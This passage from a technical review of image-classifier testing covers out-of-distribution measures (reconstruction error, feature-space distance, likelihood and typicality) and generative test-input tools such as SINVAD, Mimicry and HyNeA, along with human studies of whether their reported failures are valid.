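Mirzae and colleagues also use a generator to make near images. They train a diffusion model on the normal images and stop before training is complete. Training brings the generator's distribution closer to the real one, so a generator stopped late enough should produce images that are close to the real ones but slightly off. One detector, PANDA, did 40 percentage points worse on these images than on ordinary unfamiliar ones. Testers more often use a fully trained generator and assume that its images are near because it fits the training data well, but a good overall fit doesn't guarantee that any particular image is close.

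In the remaining meaning, a near image matches the training data in everything except one stated change, such as a different background. This meaning comes from *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023), which generates new images rather than editing existing photographs. For each class, an optimisation procedure finds an artificial "word" that makes Stable Diffusion reproduce the look of that class in the training set. The tester can then use this word in a prompt about a beach or a snowy field.

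Their example of plates on grass shows why the artificial word is needed. When the prompt used the ordinary word "plate", a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, got only 2 per cent of the images right. With the artificial word it got 75 per cent right, compared with 90 per cent for plates without the grass. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but Stable Diffusion drew almost all of its plates empty when given the ordinary word. The classifier got only 6 per cent right on pictures of empty plates made with the artificial word. The grass therefore caused a modest loss, and the missing food, an unintended second change, caused most of the failure. Similarly, a prompt for a 50 sign in snow might also change the typeface, and a tester could blame the snow for the resulting errors.

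### Reconstruction error

A common way to measure distance from the training data is to train an autoencoder on it, such as a variational autoencoder (VAE), and see how well it rebuilds an image. It should rebuild familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly. For an image W pixels wide and H pixels high with C colour channels, the reconstruction error is

e = (1 / WHC) × Σ (x − x′)²,

where x is an original pixel value, x′ is the rebuilt one, and the sum runs over all pixels and channels. The tester also needs a threshold above which an image counts as too far away.

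Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, set the threshold with the help of images that are known to be wrong for the task. Their method, usually called DAIV, has four steps:

1. Train a VAE on the same images as the system under test. For each image, the decoder gives a probability distribution over pixel values, from which DAIV calculates how probable the original image is. This "reconstruction probability" is high for familiar images.
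2. Choose an anomaly set, which is a second dataset with images of the same size but entirely different classes.
3. Compute the reconstruction probability for images from both datasets and try a range of thresholds. Keep the one with the highest F-measure, which is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of flagged images that belong in the flagged group and R is the share of that group that the threshold catches.
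4. Label any test image below the threshold invalid.

By this standard, an average of 42 per cent of the images from three test generators were invalid. But Dola and colleagues count only inputs from the training distribution as valid. A clear photograph of an Austrian 50 sign could therefore be invalid for a classifier trained in Germany, even though drivers can read it. The threshold also depends on the anomaly set. If a tester uses pictures of clothing as the anomalies for a digit classifier, even a loose threshold will separate the clothing from the digits, and many badly distorted digits may pass as valid.

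SelfOracle, a monitor for self-driving cars by Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, needs no anomaly set. It records the reconstruction errors of images from normal driving and fits a Gamma distribution to them. This is a skewed bell curve for positive quantities, and it suits the errors because they are averages of squared pixel differences, which are themselves roughly normal. The engineer then decides what share ε of normal images may trigger a false alarm, and the threshold is

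θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the fitted curve. In their worked example, the fitted curve has shape 15 and rate 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. If the engineer accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of normal images, the threshold comes to about 0.065.

SelfOracle averages the error over several frames so that one odd image doesn't set off an alarm. Stocco and Calzana tested it in a driving simulator, where they added darkness, rain, snow and fog that the driving models had not seen in training. Over 72 simulations, it predicted 77 per cent of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with false alarms in about 1 per cent of normal driving.

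However, many alarms in the unfamiliar conditions were unnecessary. For one driving model, with ε at 5 per cent, a VAE version of SelfOracle gave warning in 149 of the 196 periods leading up to a crash or departure. It also raised 304 alarms that were not followed by a crash or departure. In those cases, the monitor correctly detected unusual conditions, but the car coped with them.

SelfOracle's threshold controls only how many normal images it rejects and does not measure how many abnormal ones it accepts. DAIV estimates the latter, but for only one anomaly set. Neither threshold can replace human assessors, whom Riccio and Tonella compared with automated validators. Reconstruction error may also be very low for a blank grey rectangle even if the training set contains nothing like it, and neither method fixes this.

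### Distance in the model's own features

Another approach is to measure distance inside the model being tested. A classifier's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, which the final layer uses to choose a class. If two images have similar features, the classifier treats them similarly, so a tester can measure how far a new image's features are from those of the closest training images.

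Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, describe a standard version. The tester passes n training images through the classifier and rescales each list of features to length one. For each image, the tester finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the others and sorts these distances. With an accepted error rate α of 1 per cent, the threshold is the distance that 99 per cent of the training images do not exceed. A new image counts as OOD if its own k-th neighbour is farther away than that. (Mirzae and colleagues use a similar score, the sum of the squared distances to the k nearest neighbours.)

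Rainey and colleagues tested whether this distance predicts errors on radar images of ten classes of target. They trained 50 copies of a small network on simulated images with heavy random noise added, because the noise made the network better at classifying real radar images. They examined four of the copies in detail, and the table gives the range across these four, in per cent, with k = 1.

| Images | Flagged as far | Accuracy, flagged | Accuracy, not flagged |
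|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3–1.6 | 69.2–82.7 | 94.0–96.4 |
| Simulated, without noise | 48.3–92.0 | 91.7–98.3 | 83.2–99.9 |
| Real, from similar angles | 15.8–32.1 | 52.2–77.8 | 76.3–91.7 |
| Real, from a higher angle | 81.6–95.6 | 25.0–79.8 | 35.7–100 |

The method flagged half to nine tenths of the noiseless simulated images, yet the networks classified more than 90 per cent of the flagged ones correctly. It flagged far fewer of the real images from similar angles, although the networks made more mistakes on them. A tester who ranked the two sets by distance would therefore have wrongly judged the simulated set more dangerous. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the method is not a good proxy for whether a model can do its task.

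The noiseless images were unusual OOD inputs because they were cleaner than anything in training. They were far from the training data in a direction that made the task easier, and distance doesn't measure direction. Distance was informative within the set of real images from similar angles, where all four networks did worse on the flagged images by 10 to 24 percentage points. Across the 50 networks, this was also the only set where the share of unflagged images correlated significantly with higher accuracy, and that correlation was weak (0.36). Distance in feature space can thus help a tester choose which images to inspect first within one collection, but it is a poor basis for comparing collections.

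### High likelihood and typical images

Generative models seem to offer a more principled measure of nearness. Some can calculate a likelihood for any image, which is the probability density the model assigns to it. If the model has learned the training distribution, images from that distribution should have high likelihoods and other images should have low ones.

A generative model can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to its own training data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses two examples. Glow, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to its training images, which include frogs and ships. Another model, trained on pictures of clothing, gave its highest likelihood to an all-black image. Yet when researchers drew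 samples from these models, they never got house numbers from the first or all-black images from the second.

Nalisnick and colleagues suspect the explanation is the difference between density and typicality. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a very dense region can still contain almost no samples if it is small enough. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most likely sequence of 512 tosses is all heads. But that sequence will almost certainly never occur, because vastly more sequences have around 307 heads.

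The latent space of an image generator often has a standard normal distribution in 512 dimensions, in which each of the 512 coordinates comes from its own bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density at a point z is proportional to

exp(−‖z‖² / 2),

where ‖z‖ is the distance from the origin, so the densest point is the origin itself. The squared distance of a random sample is the sum of 512 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1. A typical sample therefore lies about √512, or 22.6, from the origin. The spread around this value is only about 0.7, so practically all samples fall in a thin shell between about 20 and 25. The density at the origin is about 10¹¹¹ times the density in the shell, but the shell has so much more volume that it receives essentially all the samples.

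An image can therefore be too likely to be typical. A simple typicality score, which *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) sets out, is

S(x) = | log p(x) + H |,

where p(x) is the likelihood of the image and H is the average of −log p over held-out training images. The score is high for images with unusually low or unusually high likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues apply the same idea to a batch of images. They compare the batch's average log-likelihood with that of the training set, and reject the batch if the gap is larger than random batches of held-out images would normally produce.

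This test worked in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed, but results for the same pair of datasets varied greatly between generative models. Testers also usually need to judge a single image, which is harder. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that the typical set is difficult to extend beyond simple distributions, such as those with independent coordinates, and that nobody had yet made it work for single images in general.

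Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise the deeper objection that density depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose the brightness b of a set of images is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every value has density 1. If an engineer records the square of the brightness instead, s = b², the density becomes 1/(2√s), which is highest for dark images. The images and their probabilities have not changed, but the dark ones now look closer to the centre of the distribution. The typicality score uses the same density, so it has the same problem. A tester who uses either score assumes that the chosen way of recording images, usually as raw pixel values, is the right one.

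Likelihood computed on raw pixels largely tracks how simple an image is. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric* notes that likelihood correlates strongly with how well ordinary software can compress the image. According to *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022), one model gave very high likelihoods to sketches and artistic renditions that its training data barely represented. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images that diffusion models rate most likely and found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training sets contained no cartoons. A tester who kept only the generated road signs with the highest likelihoods might well end up with smooth, blurred discs.

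A more accurate density model does not necessarily detect OOD images better. Li and colleagues fitted one to the features of ImageNet photographs, then made it less accurate in steps, and it detected OOD images better at each step. Researchers have proposed many corrections, including dividing out the likelihood under a second model and adjusting for the complexity of the image. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes these for reducing everything to one or a few numbers. Its own method keeps much more detail but works only on batches of images, so it does not solve the problem for a single image.

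### Moving generated images towards the average

Despite these problems, many image generators have a control that deliberately moves latent points towards the dense centre. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied how this control, called truncation, affects test images. It replaces a latent point w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

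where w̄ is the average latent point and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and lower values pull the point towards the average. In the 512-dimensional normal space, ψ = 0.6 would move a typical point from 22.6 to about 13.6 from the origin, where random sampling would practically never put one. StyleGAN2, the generator in the study, applies truncation in an intermediate space with a different distribution, so these figures are only an analogy.

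The study's main search mixed the latent points of two classes until the classifier's prediction changed. For each setting, two people looked at 25 of the resulting images and judged whether each still showed the original class. The diversity column gives the average visual distance between the images judged valid, and the last column gives the number of valid failures per 100 starting points. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits.

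| Dataset | ψ | Judged valid, of 25 | Diversity | Valid failures per 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 11 | 0.194 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 4.4 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 17 | 0.143 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 13 | 0.424 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 17 | 0.383 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.338 | 13.5 |

Moderate truncation gave more recognisable images and at least twice as many valid failures for the same number of starts, but the images were less varied. On a third dataset, of clothing, people judged 23 of 25 images valid even without truncation, so there was little room for improvement. The samples are small, and the difference between 20 and 17 valid digits could easily be chance, though the rise from 11 to 20 is less likely to be.

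People found images from truncated points easier to recognise, even though these points are less typical of the generator's latent distribution. This complicates the case for typicality, because a tester who wants recognisable images has a reason to move towards the average. Bent, tilted or partly hidden signs are far from the average sign, so they would probably be among the first to disappear from the test.

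### A test set made to match ImageNet

People can also try to get near images by repeating how the original ones were collected. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, now a standard reference on how much small differences in a test set can matter. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and gave paid online workers the same instructions for checking the labels.

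Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images, so the random error was about one percentage point, too small to explain the drop.

Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on the new ImageNet test images because those images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, accuracies rose almost to their original levels. They also considered whether the drop came from researchers tuning their models to the old test images over the years. In that case, the newest models should have gained little or nothing on the new images, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

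In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a reason the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets on selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that an image shows its label. They estimated it from about ten workers per image, so each estimate was noisy.

Engstrom and colleagues explain the effect with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone tosses every coin ten times and discards any that ever land tails. The remaining fair coins match the others on the recorded tosses, but they would still land heads only about half the time if tossed again. Similarly, most Flickr candidates had lower true selection frequencies than ImageNet images, so a candidate with a high score was more likely to have been lucky.

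When Engstrom and colleagues measured again with 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the old images and 80.7 per cent for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Much of the drop came from images that people also found harder to label, so the original result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that models break down on almost identical data.

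The same bias can affect a tester who filters generated images by any noisy measure of nearness. If most candidates are poor, many of those that just pass the threshold will have passed by luck. The tester can check for this by having fresh judges or a separately trained network rescore the accepted images, and reporting the second score.

### Models trained on images from the web

All these measures compare an image with a known set of training images. Many newer vision models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, and it is much less clear what lies outside such a set. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for LAION, a public collection of web images. Researchers had long tested models on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and similar damage to ImageNet photographs. The damaged images differed from what a model trained on clean photographs had seen, but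 LAION already contains plenty of blurred and noisy pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues think that models trained on it have probably seen every realistic kind of damage.

They therefore designed six artificial distortions. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, another cuts it into bent vertical strips, and a third covers it with geometric shapes. They offer three kinds of evidence that the results are farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is:

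- Searches of LAION easily turned up pictures resembling the damage in ImageNet-C.
- Models did much worse on the new images.
- The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the averages and spreads of two sets of images in a network's features, was about 70 between LAION and the new images, against about 40 for ImageNet-C.

The poor performance is weak evidence that the images are far from the training data, because the designers chose distortions that models handled poorly and strengthened them until either people or a standard model performed no better than chance. The FID figures are more independent evidence, though they describe whole sets of images and depend on the network used to extract the features. The best models also matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on these distortions, so even images designed to be far from the training data did not always cause models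 to fail.

*OODBench* (2026) estimates how much the content of its test images overlaps with the training data of models whose data are public. It concludes with 95 per cent confidence that the overlap is at most 5 per cent for at least 90 per cent of those models. Outsiders cannot make the same check when a developer keeps its training data private, so *OODBench* has to base its claims about closed models on the open ones.

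A road-sign image that is far from everything on the web would probably be too artificial for a car's camera to record. An image's nearness to the web data is weak evidence that a web-trained model will classify it correctly, since a few snow-covered signs among hundreds of millions of pictures may have taught the model very little. A carmaker that adapts such a model with its own German daylight photographs can measure how far a night-time image is from those photographs. But it can't conclude from that distance that the model has never learned from signs at night, because the earlier training may have included them.

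## How test images are generated and checked

A test input generator reports a failure when the classifier's output differs from the image's expected label. That label can be wrong, and in several studies people who looked at the generated images often disagreed with it. To interpret a reported failure, a tester therefore needs to know how the generator made the image and what a person sees in it.

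### Validity, realism and label preservation

Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it a label from that domain. Realism, a separate property, means that the image looks like one a camera could have taken. Their example is a digitally altered image of a dog that looks very unrealistic but that people still recognise as an animal. Label preservation means that the original label is still correct for the altered image.

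Suppose a generator starts from a photograph of a 30 sign. It could produce any of these images:

| Generated image | Valid | Realistic | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cartoon of a 30 sign with purple digits | Yes | No | Yes |
| A photograph-like sign on which the 3 has closed into an 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A photograph-like sign too blurred for anyone to read | No | Yes | Nobody can tell |
| A patchwork of sky, asphalt and pieces of digits | No | No | Nobody can tell |

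Riccio and Tonella count a reported failure as a true misclassification only if the image is valid and its original label still applies. By that standard, misreading the purple cartoon sign counts, even though no car's camera will ever record one.

### Changing pixels or redrawing the object

The oldest generators change the pixels of an existing image. DeepXplore brightens or darkens the whole picture, covers a patch with random pixels, or alters small squares. DLFuzz adds faint noise. Both use the tested network's internal workings to choose changes likely to cause an error and to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. Riccio and Tonella consider such tools better suited to security testing than to testing normal function, because a camera would rarely produce these corruptions unless it was broken. The tools also cannot produce images very different from the ones they start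 with.

DeepJanus, an earlier tool by Riccio and Tonella, changes a parametric model of the object instead. It traces a handwritten digit as a set of curves, moves their control points slightly, and redraws the digit. A tester could do the same with a road sign by modelling the shape of its digits, its tilt and its colours. The approach needs a good parametric model, and nobody has found one for complex scenes such as photographs of pizza.

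DeepJanus searches for pairs of very similar images, one of which the classifier gets right and the other wrong. Together, these pairs trace a "frontier of behaviours". The DeepJanus paper compares this frontier with the validity domain, the part of the input space where the system is expected to work. The classifier fails on digits that people can read if the frontier runs through the validity domain, but only on scribbles if the frontier lies outside it. This is consistent with an earlier study by the same researchers, which found that errors were more likely to involve invalid images when the tested classifier was good. A high share of invalid failures can therefore mean that the generator is poor, that the classifier is good, or both.

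### Searching a latent space

Other generators look for failures in the latent space of a generative model. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, use a VAE that takes a class label as an extra input. The program picks a label, picks a latent point u, decodes the two into an image, and reports a failure if the classifier's output differs from the label. It can pick u at random or search for a point with a high value of

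C(u) = w₁ × uncertainty(u) + w₂ × Σ exp(−uᵢ²),

where the first term is high when the tested classifier is unsure about the decoded image, the second is high when the coordinates uᵢ are close to zero, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that the tester sets. The second term is there because points far from the centre tend to decode into strange images. In two dimensions, for example, a standard normal distribution is about 3,000 times denser at (1, 1) than at (3, 3). Like truncation, this term pulls the search towards average-looking objects.

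SINVAD, by Kang, Feldt and Yoo, encodes a labelled image with a VAE and adds random numbers to its latent coordinates. It keeps changes that lower the classifier's confidence in the original label or make the image more "surprising", which it measures by comparing the classifier's internal responses to the image with its responses to the training images. A related tool, Feature Perturbations, changes the outputs of a generator's early layers and keeps them within the range seen in training.

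Mimicry, which Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, aims at the boundary between two chosen classes. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator whose latent vector has several layers. In one version, the first three layers mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour. Mimicry generates an image of the starting class and finds the classifier's second most likely class for it. It then generates an image of that second class and mixes the two vectors layer by layer:

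w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w₁,

where w₀ and w₁ are the two vectors and κ sets the proportion for each layer. The search adjusts κ until the classifier gives both classes nearly equal scores. A tester could thus give a 50 sign some of the shape of an 80 while keeping its colours.

Mimicry's images stay on the intended boundary more reliably than those from the older tools. On ImageNet, the original class dropped out of the classifier's top two for 7 per cent of Mimicry's images and 59 per cent of SINVAD's. On house numbers, this happened for 1 per cent of Mimicry's images, 23 per cent of SINVAD's and 28 per cent of DeepJanus's. But images on a classifier's boundary may be hard for people too. If a person can't decide whether a digit is a 5 or an 8, neither answer from the classifier can be counted as an error.

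### Simulators and text prompts

A simulator gives the tester direct control over a scene and labels each pixel automatically, but its images look artificial. DESIGNATE, a tool by Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, searches over simulator settings and passes each rendered image through a generative adversarial network (GAN) that makes it look more like a photograph. The network under test then assigns every pixel to a class such as road or car. Its output is checked against the simulator's labels, which remain correct only if the GAN has not moved, removed or repainted anything important.

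Text-to-image models can generate test images without a simulator or a starting photograph. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal prompt such a model with the name of a class and collect the images that the classifier gets wrong. They group similar failures, have a captioning program describe each group, and use the descriptions as new prompts. If the classifier's error rate is also unusually high on the new images, the description points to a candidate weakness. Engineers can then look for real photographs that match a description such as "a speed limit sign in front of a yellow wall".

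### A latent search step by step

Maryam and colleagues used one search procedure with all three kinds of generative model that they compared. It works as follows:

1. Start from a latent vector z whose image the classifier reads correctly. The vector comes from a labelled photograph with a VAE and is random with a GAN or Stable Diffusion.
2. Make 25 variants, z′ = z + δε, where ε is a list of random numbers from a bell curve and δ is the step size.
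3. Turn the variants into images, run the classifier on them and compute for each one: fitness = score of the expected class − highest score of any other class.
4. If any fitness is below zero, report that image as a failure and stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the 10 variants with the lowest fitness. Refill the population by joining the first part of one vector to the last part of another and adding new noise.
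6. If the best fitness has not changed, double δ. If it has, return δ to its starting value. Move any coordinate of the new vectors that has left the range seen in training back inside it, and return to step 3, for at most 250 rounds.

Suppose the classifier gives an image of a 50 sign a score of 0.90 for "50" and 0.06 for "80". The fitness is 0.84. If a later variant scores 0.45 for "50" and 0.48 for "80", its fitness is −0.03, and the program reports a failure.

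This fitness doesn't reward an image for still showing a 50. The search can effectively lower the score for "50" by drawing an 80, and it will accept that image as readily as one that exposes a real weakness in the classifier. Keeping the coordinates within their usual range helps to prevent strange images, but it doesn't rule out an ordinary 80. With a GAN or Stable Diffusion, the class label or prompt helps to keep the image in the expected class, although it doesn't always succeed.

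### Steering a diffusion model with the classifier's predictions

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a generator that replaces the random changes with calculated ones. HyNeA starts with a trained diffusion model and freezes all its weights. It then copies some of the model's layers into a second network, the HyperNet, and trains only that network, separately for each test image.

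Each frozen layer passes its output to the next, and the HyperNet adds a correction:

z⁽ʲ⁾ = Fⱼ(z⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾; y, t) + γGⱼ(z⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + φ(c); y, t).

Here z⁽ʲ⁾ is the output of layer j, Fⱼ is the frozen layer, Gⱼ is its trainable copy, y is the class or prompt, and t is the current denoising step. The control signal c is the tested classifier's prediction, which φ reshapes so it can be added to the image data. The correction strength γ starts at zero, so the first image is the one the unmodified diffusion model would have made.

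This rule comes from ControlNet, an established method for guiding diffusion models with inputs such as sketches or poses. Training a ControlNet requires many images paired with the desired guidance. HyNeA avoids this because the tested classifier itself supplies the feedback. For a classifier, HyNeA minimises

L = √Σ(x − x₀)² − sₖ + log Σ exp(sᵢ),

where x₀ is the first image, x is the current one, sᵢ is the classifier's raw score for class i, and k is the wrong class that the tester wants it to output. The first term grows as the pixels move away from the first image. The other two together form the cross-entropy loss, which shrinks as the score for the wrong class rises above the rest.

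HyNeA generates an image, computes the loss, and works backwards through the classifier and all the denoising steps to find how each HyperNet weight affected the loss. It then adjusts the weights slightly and generates the image again, repeating this until the classifier's prediction changes. On ImageNet this took about 17 to 25 runs of the classifier on average, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry. But HyNeA needs access to the tested model's internals, which a carmaker that buys its classifier from a supplier may not have.

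Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry and with GIFTbench, the Stable Diffusion version of the search by Maryam and colleagues. They adapted Mimicry to use HyNeA's loss. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed.

| Task | HyNeA | GIFTbench | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ImageNet classifiers | 100 | 100 | 82–95 |
| Recognising attributes of faces | 100 | 47 | 1 |
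| Detecting objects in road scenes | 100 | 72 | Not run |

A changed prediction isn't necessarily an error, because the object in the image may have changed too. Weissl and colleagues therefore asked people to judge whether the original class was still present in ImageNet pictures and to score how realistic the pictures were. They received 20 usable sets of answers. The table shows realism on a scale from 0 to 1.

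| Generator | Original class still present | Realism | Rater unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 79% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| GIFTbench | 46% | 0.44 | 7.5% |
| Mimicry | 29% | 0.39 | 7.5% |

By these ratings, about one in five of HyNeA's reported failures is doubtful, even though its failure rate is 100 per cent. HyNeA still did clearly better than the other two tools, and the differences were statistically significant, but the evidence is thin. Each rater saw one of two batches, with one image per class and tool, so HyNeA's scores are based on 20 images and GIFTbench's on four. Agreement between raters was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). HyNeA also used a newer image generator than the other tools, which may explain some of the gain in realism.

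Image quality also depends on the HyperNet's learning rate. High rates visibly damaged the images, while very low ones took up to 20 minutes per image and barely improved them. Weissl and colleagues recommend choosing a rate between these extremes for each new task. Testers could not tell from HyNeA's failure rate that they had chosen badly, because a damaged image can also change the prediction.

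### What people saw in the reported failures

Riccio and Tonella's 2023 study predates the diffusion-based tools but remains the most direct test of what older generators produce. They ran five of these generators on classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and ImageNet. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, always starting from the digit 5. All except DeepJanus, which could not run on ImageNet, also produced 20 misclassified images for that dataset, always starting from pizza.

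Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site. Two people looked at each image and either chose a class or answered that the image didn't belong to the domain. Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the two raters disagreed about validity. They also ran DAIV and SelfOracle, the two automated validators based on reconstruction by a VAE. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column covers only images that people judged valid.

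| Dataset | Generator | Valid, DAIV | Valid, SelfOracle | Valid, people | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | DeepXplore | 35 | 35 | 81 | 92 |
| Digits | DLFuzz | 37 | 85 | 100 | 99 |
| Digits | SINVAD | 97 | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| Digits | Feature Perturbations | 90 | 100 | 99 | 54 |
| Digits | DeepJanus | 97 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 51 | 99 | 77 | 79 |
| House numbers | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 96 | 50 |
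| House numbers | SINVAD | 100 | 100 | 90 | 9 |
| House numbers | Feature Perturbations | 99 | 100 | 81 | 46 |
| House numbers | DeepJanus | 0 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100 | 100 | 90 | 94 |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100 | 100 | 60 | 83 |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

People judged most of the images valid, but on house numbers an average of only 38 per cent of the valid ones had kept their label. SINVAD is the clearest case. Of its 100 reported failures on house numbers, the two raters agreed about the validity of 74. They judged 67 of these valid, but only 9 per cent of the 67, or about six images, still showed a 5. Most of the others were convincing house numbers with a different digit. If the 26 disputed images resemble these 74, people would confirm only about eight of the 100 reported failures.

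Some of the lost labels may be the raters' mistakes. DLFuzz changes the pixels only slightly, yet people saw the original digit in just half of its valid house-number images. The photographs are small and blurry, and some include neighbouring digits, so people might also misread many of the originals. Ratings of unaltered photographs would help to separate misreading from real changes. But misreading is unlikely to explain all of SINVAD's lost labels, because people saw the original digit in only 9 per cent of its valid images, compared with 50 per cent for DLFuzz.

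The validators were a poor substitute for people. On ImageNet, they accepted all 20 of SINVAD's images, while people accepted 60 per cent of the ones they agreed on among themselves. A VAE trained on such varied photographs learns to rebuild almost any combination of textures, including some that mean nothing to a person. On house numbers, the validators were instead too strict with DeepJanus. They rejected practically all of its plain black-and-white drawings, which look nothing like the training photographs, but people could still recognise 61 per cent as house numbers.

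Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people 78 per cent of the time on average, and call this a good match. But their counts imply that people judged 819 of the 914 undisputed images valid, so a program that accepted every image would have agreed with them about 90 per cent of the time. SelfOracle was right on about 81 per cent and DAIV on about 70 per cent. SelfOracle caught 29 of the 95 invalid images, all 29 from DeepJanus, and wrongly rejected 107 valid ones. Among DeepXplore's digits, it rejected 60 of the 75 valid images and accepted all 18 invalid ones. Some of DeepXplore's images were almost entirely white or black, which a VAE can probably rebuild very easily.

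The ImageNet results deserve less weight than the others. With only 20 images per tool and one class, a few different judgements would change the percentages substantially. The raters agreed on just 10 of SINVAD's ImageNet images, so its 60 per cent is six images out of ten. Riccio and Tonella also did not limit the tools' running time, so the study does not show how many valid failures each tool finds per hour.

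### Invalid images and test coverage

Invalid images can also make a set of tests look more thorough than it is. Some testers measure neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates above a chosen level. This measure is based on code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. In an ordinary program, an invalid input usually runs only the code that checks inputs and handles errors. A neural network has no such separate part, so a meaningless image activates many of the same neurons as a readable one and can raise coverage.

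Dola and colleagues measured the effect with three tools, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, on eight classifiers of digits and house numbers. In one small network of 52 neurons, the first 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 69.2 per cent of the neurons. Adding 100 invalid images raised coverage to 80.8 per cent, although the tester learned nothing more about how the network handles readable digits.

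Across all tools, networks and four versions of the measure, invalid images achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72 per cent of comparisons. This somewhat overstates the problem, because a third of the comparisons involved DeepConcolic, which produced no valid images, so its invalid ones automatically had at least as much coverage. Without DeepConcolic, the share is closer to 60 per cent.

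Dola and colleagues identified invalid images using DAIV, which checks only whether an image resembles the training data. In Riccio and Tonella's study, DAIV rejected 63 per cent of DLFuzz's digits, although people judged every digit they agreed on to be valid. Some of the coverage that Dola and colleagues attribute to invalid images therefore probably comes from digits that people can read. Their main point still holds, because neuron coverage does not distinguish readable images from unreadable ones.

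They also changed DeepXplore to search for images that cause errors and to which the VAE assigns high probability. The new version produced 5.6 times as many valid digit images as the old one and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers. The average time per valid image fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. DAIV's standard again determined which images counted as valid, so these gains show that the images resemble the training data more closely. They don't show whether people would find the images more readable or would still see the original digit.

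### The 2025 comparison of generators

In Riccio and Tonella's study, the tools differed in both their image generators and their search methods, so a poor result could have come from either. Maryam and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same search with a VAE, a GAN and Stable Diffusion. Only people judged the images, with 364 assessors in total and again two per image. Each generator got 100 starting points per task. The table shows results for the larger of the two step sizes they tried. Each cell gives the number of images that both raters judged valid and that had kept their label, followed by the number of all reported failures.

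| Task | VAE | GAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

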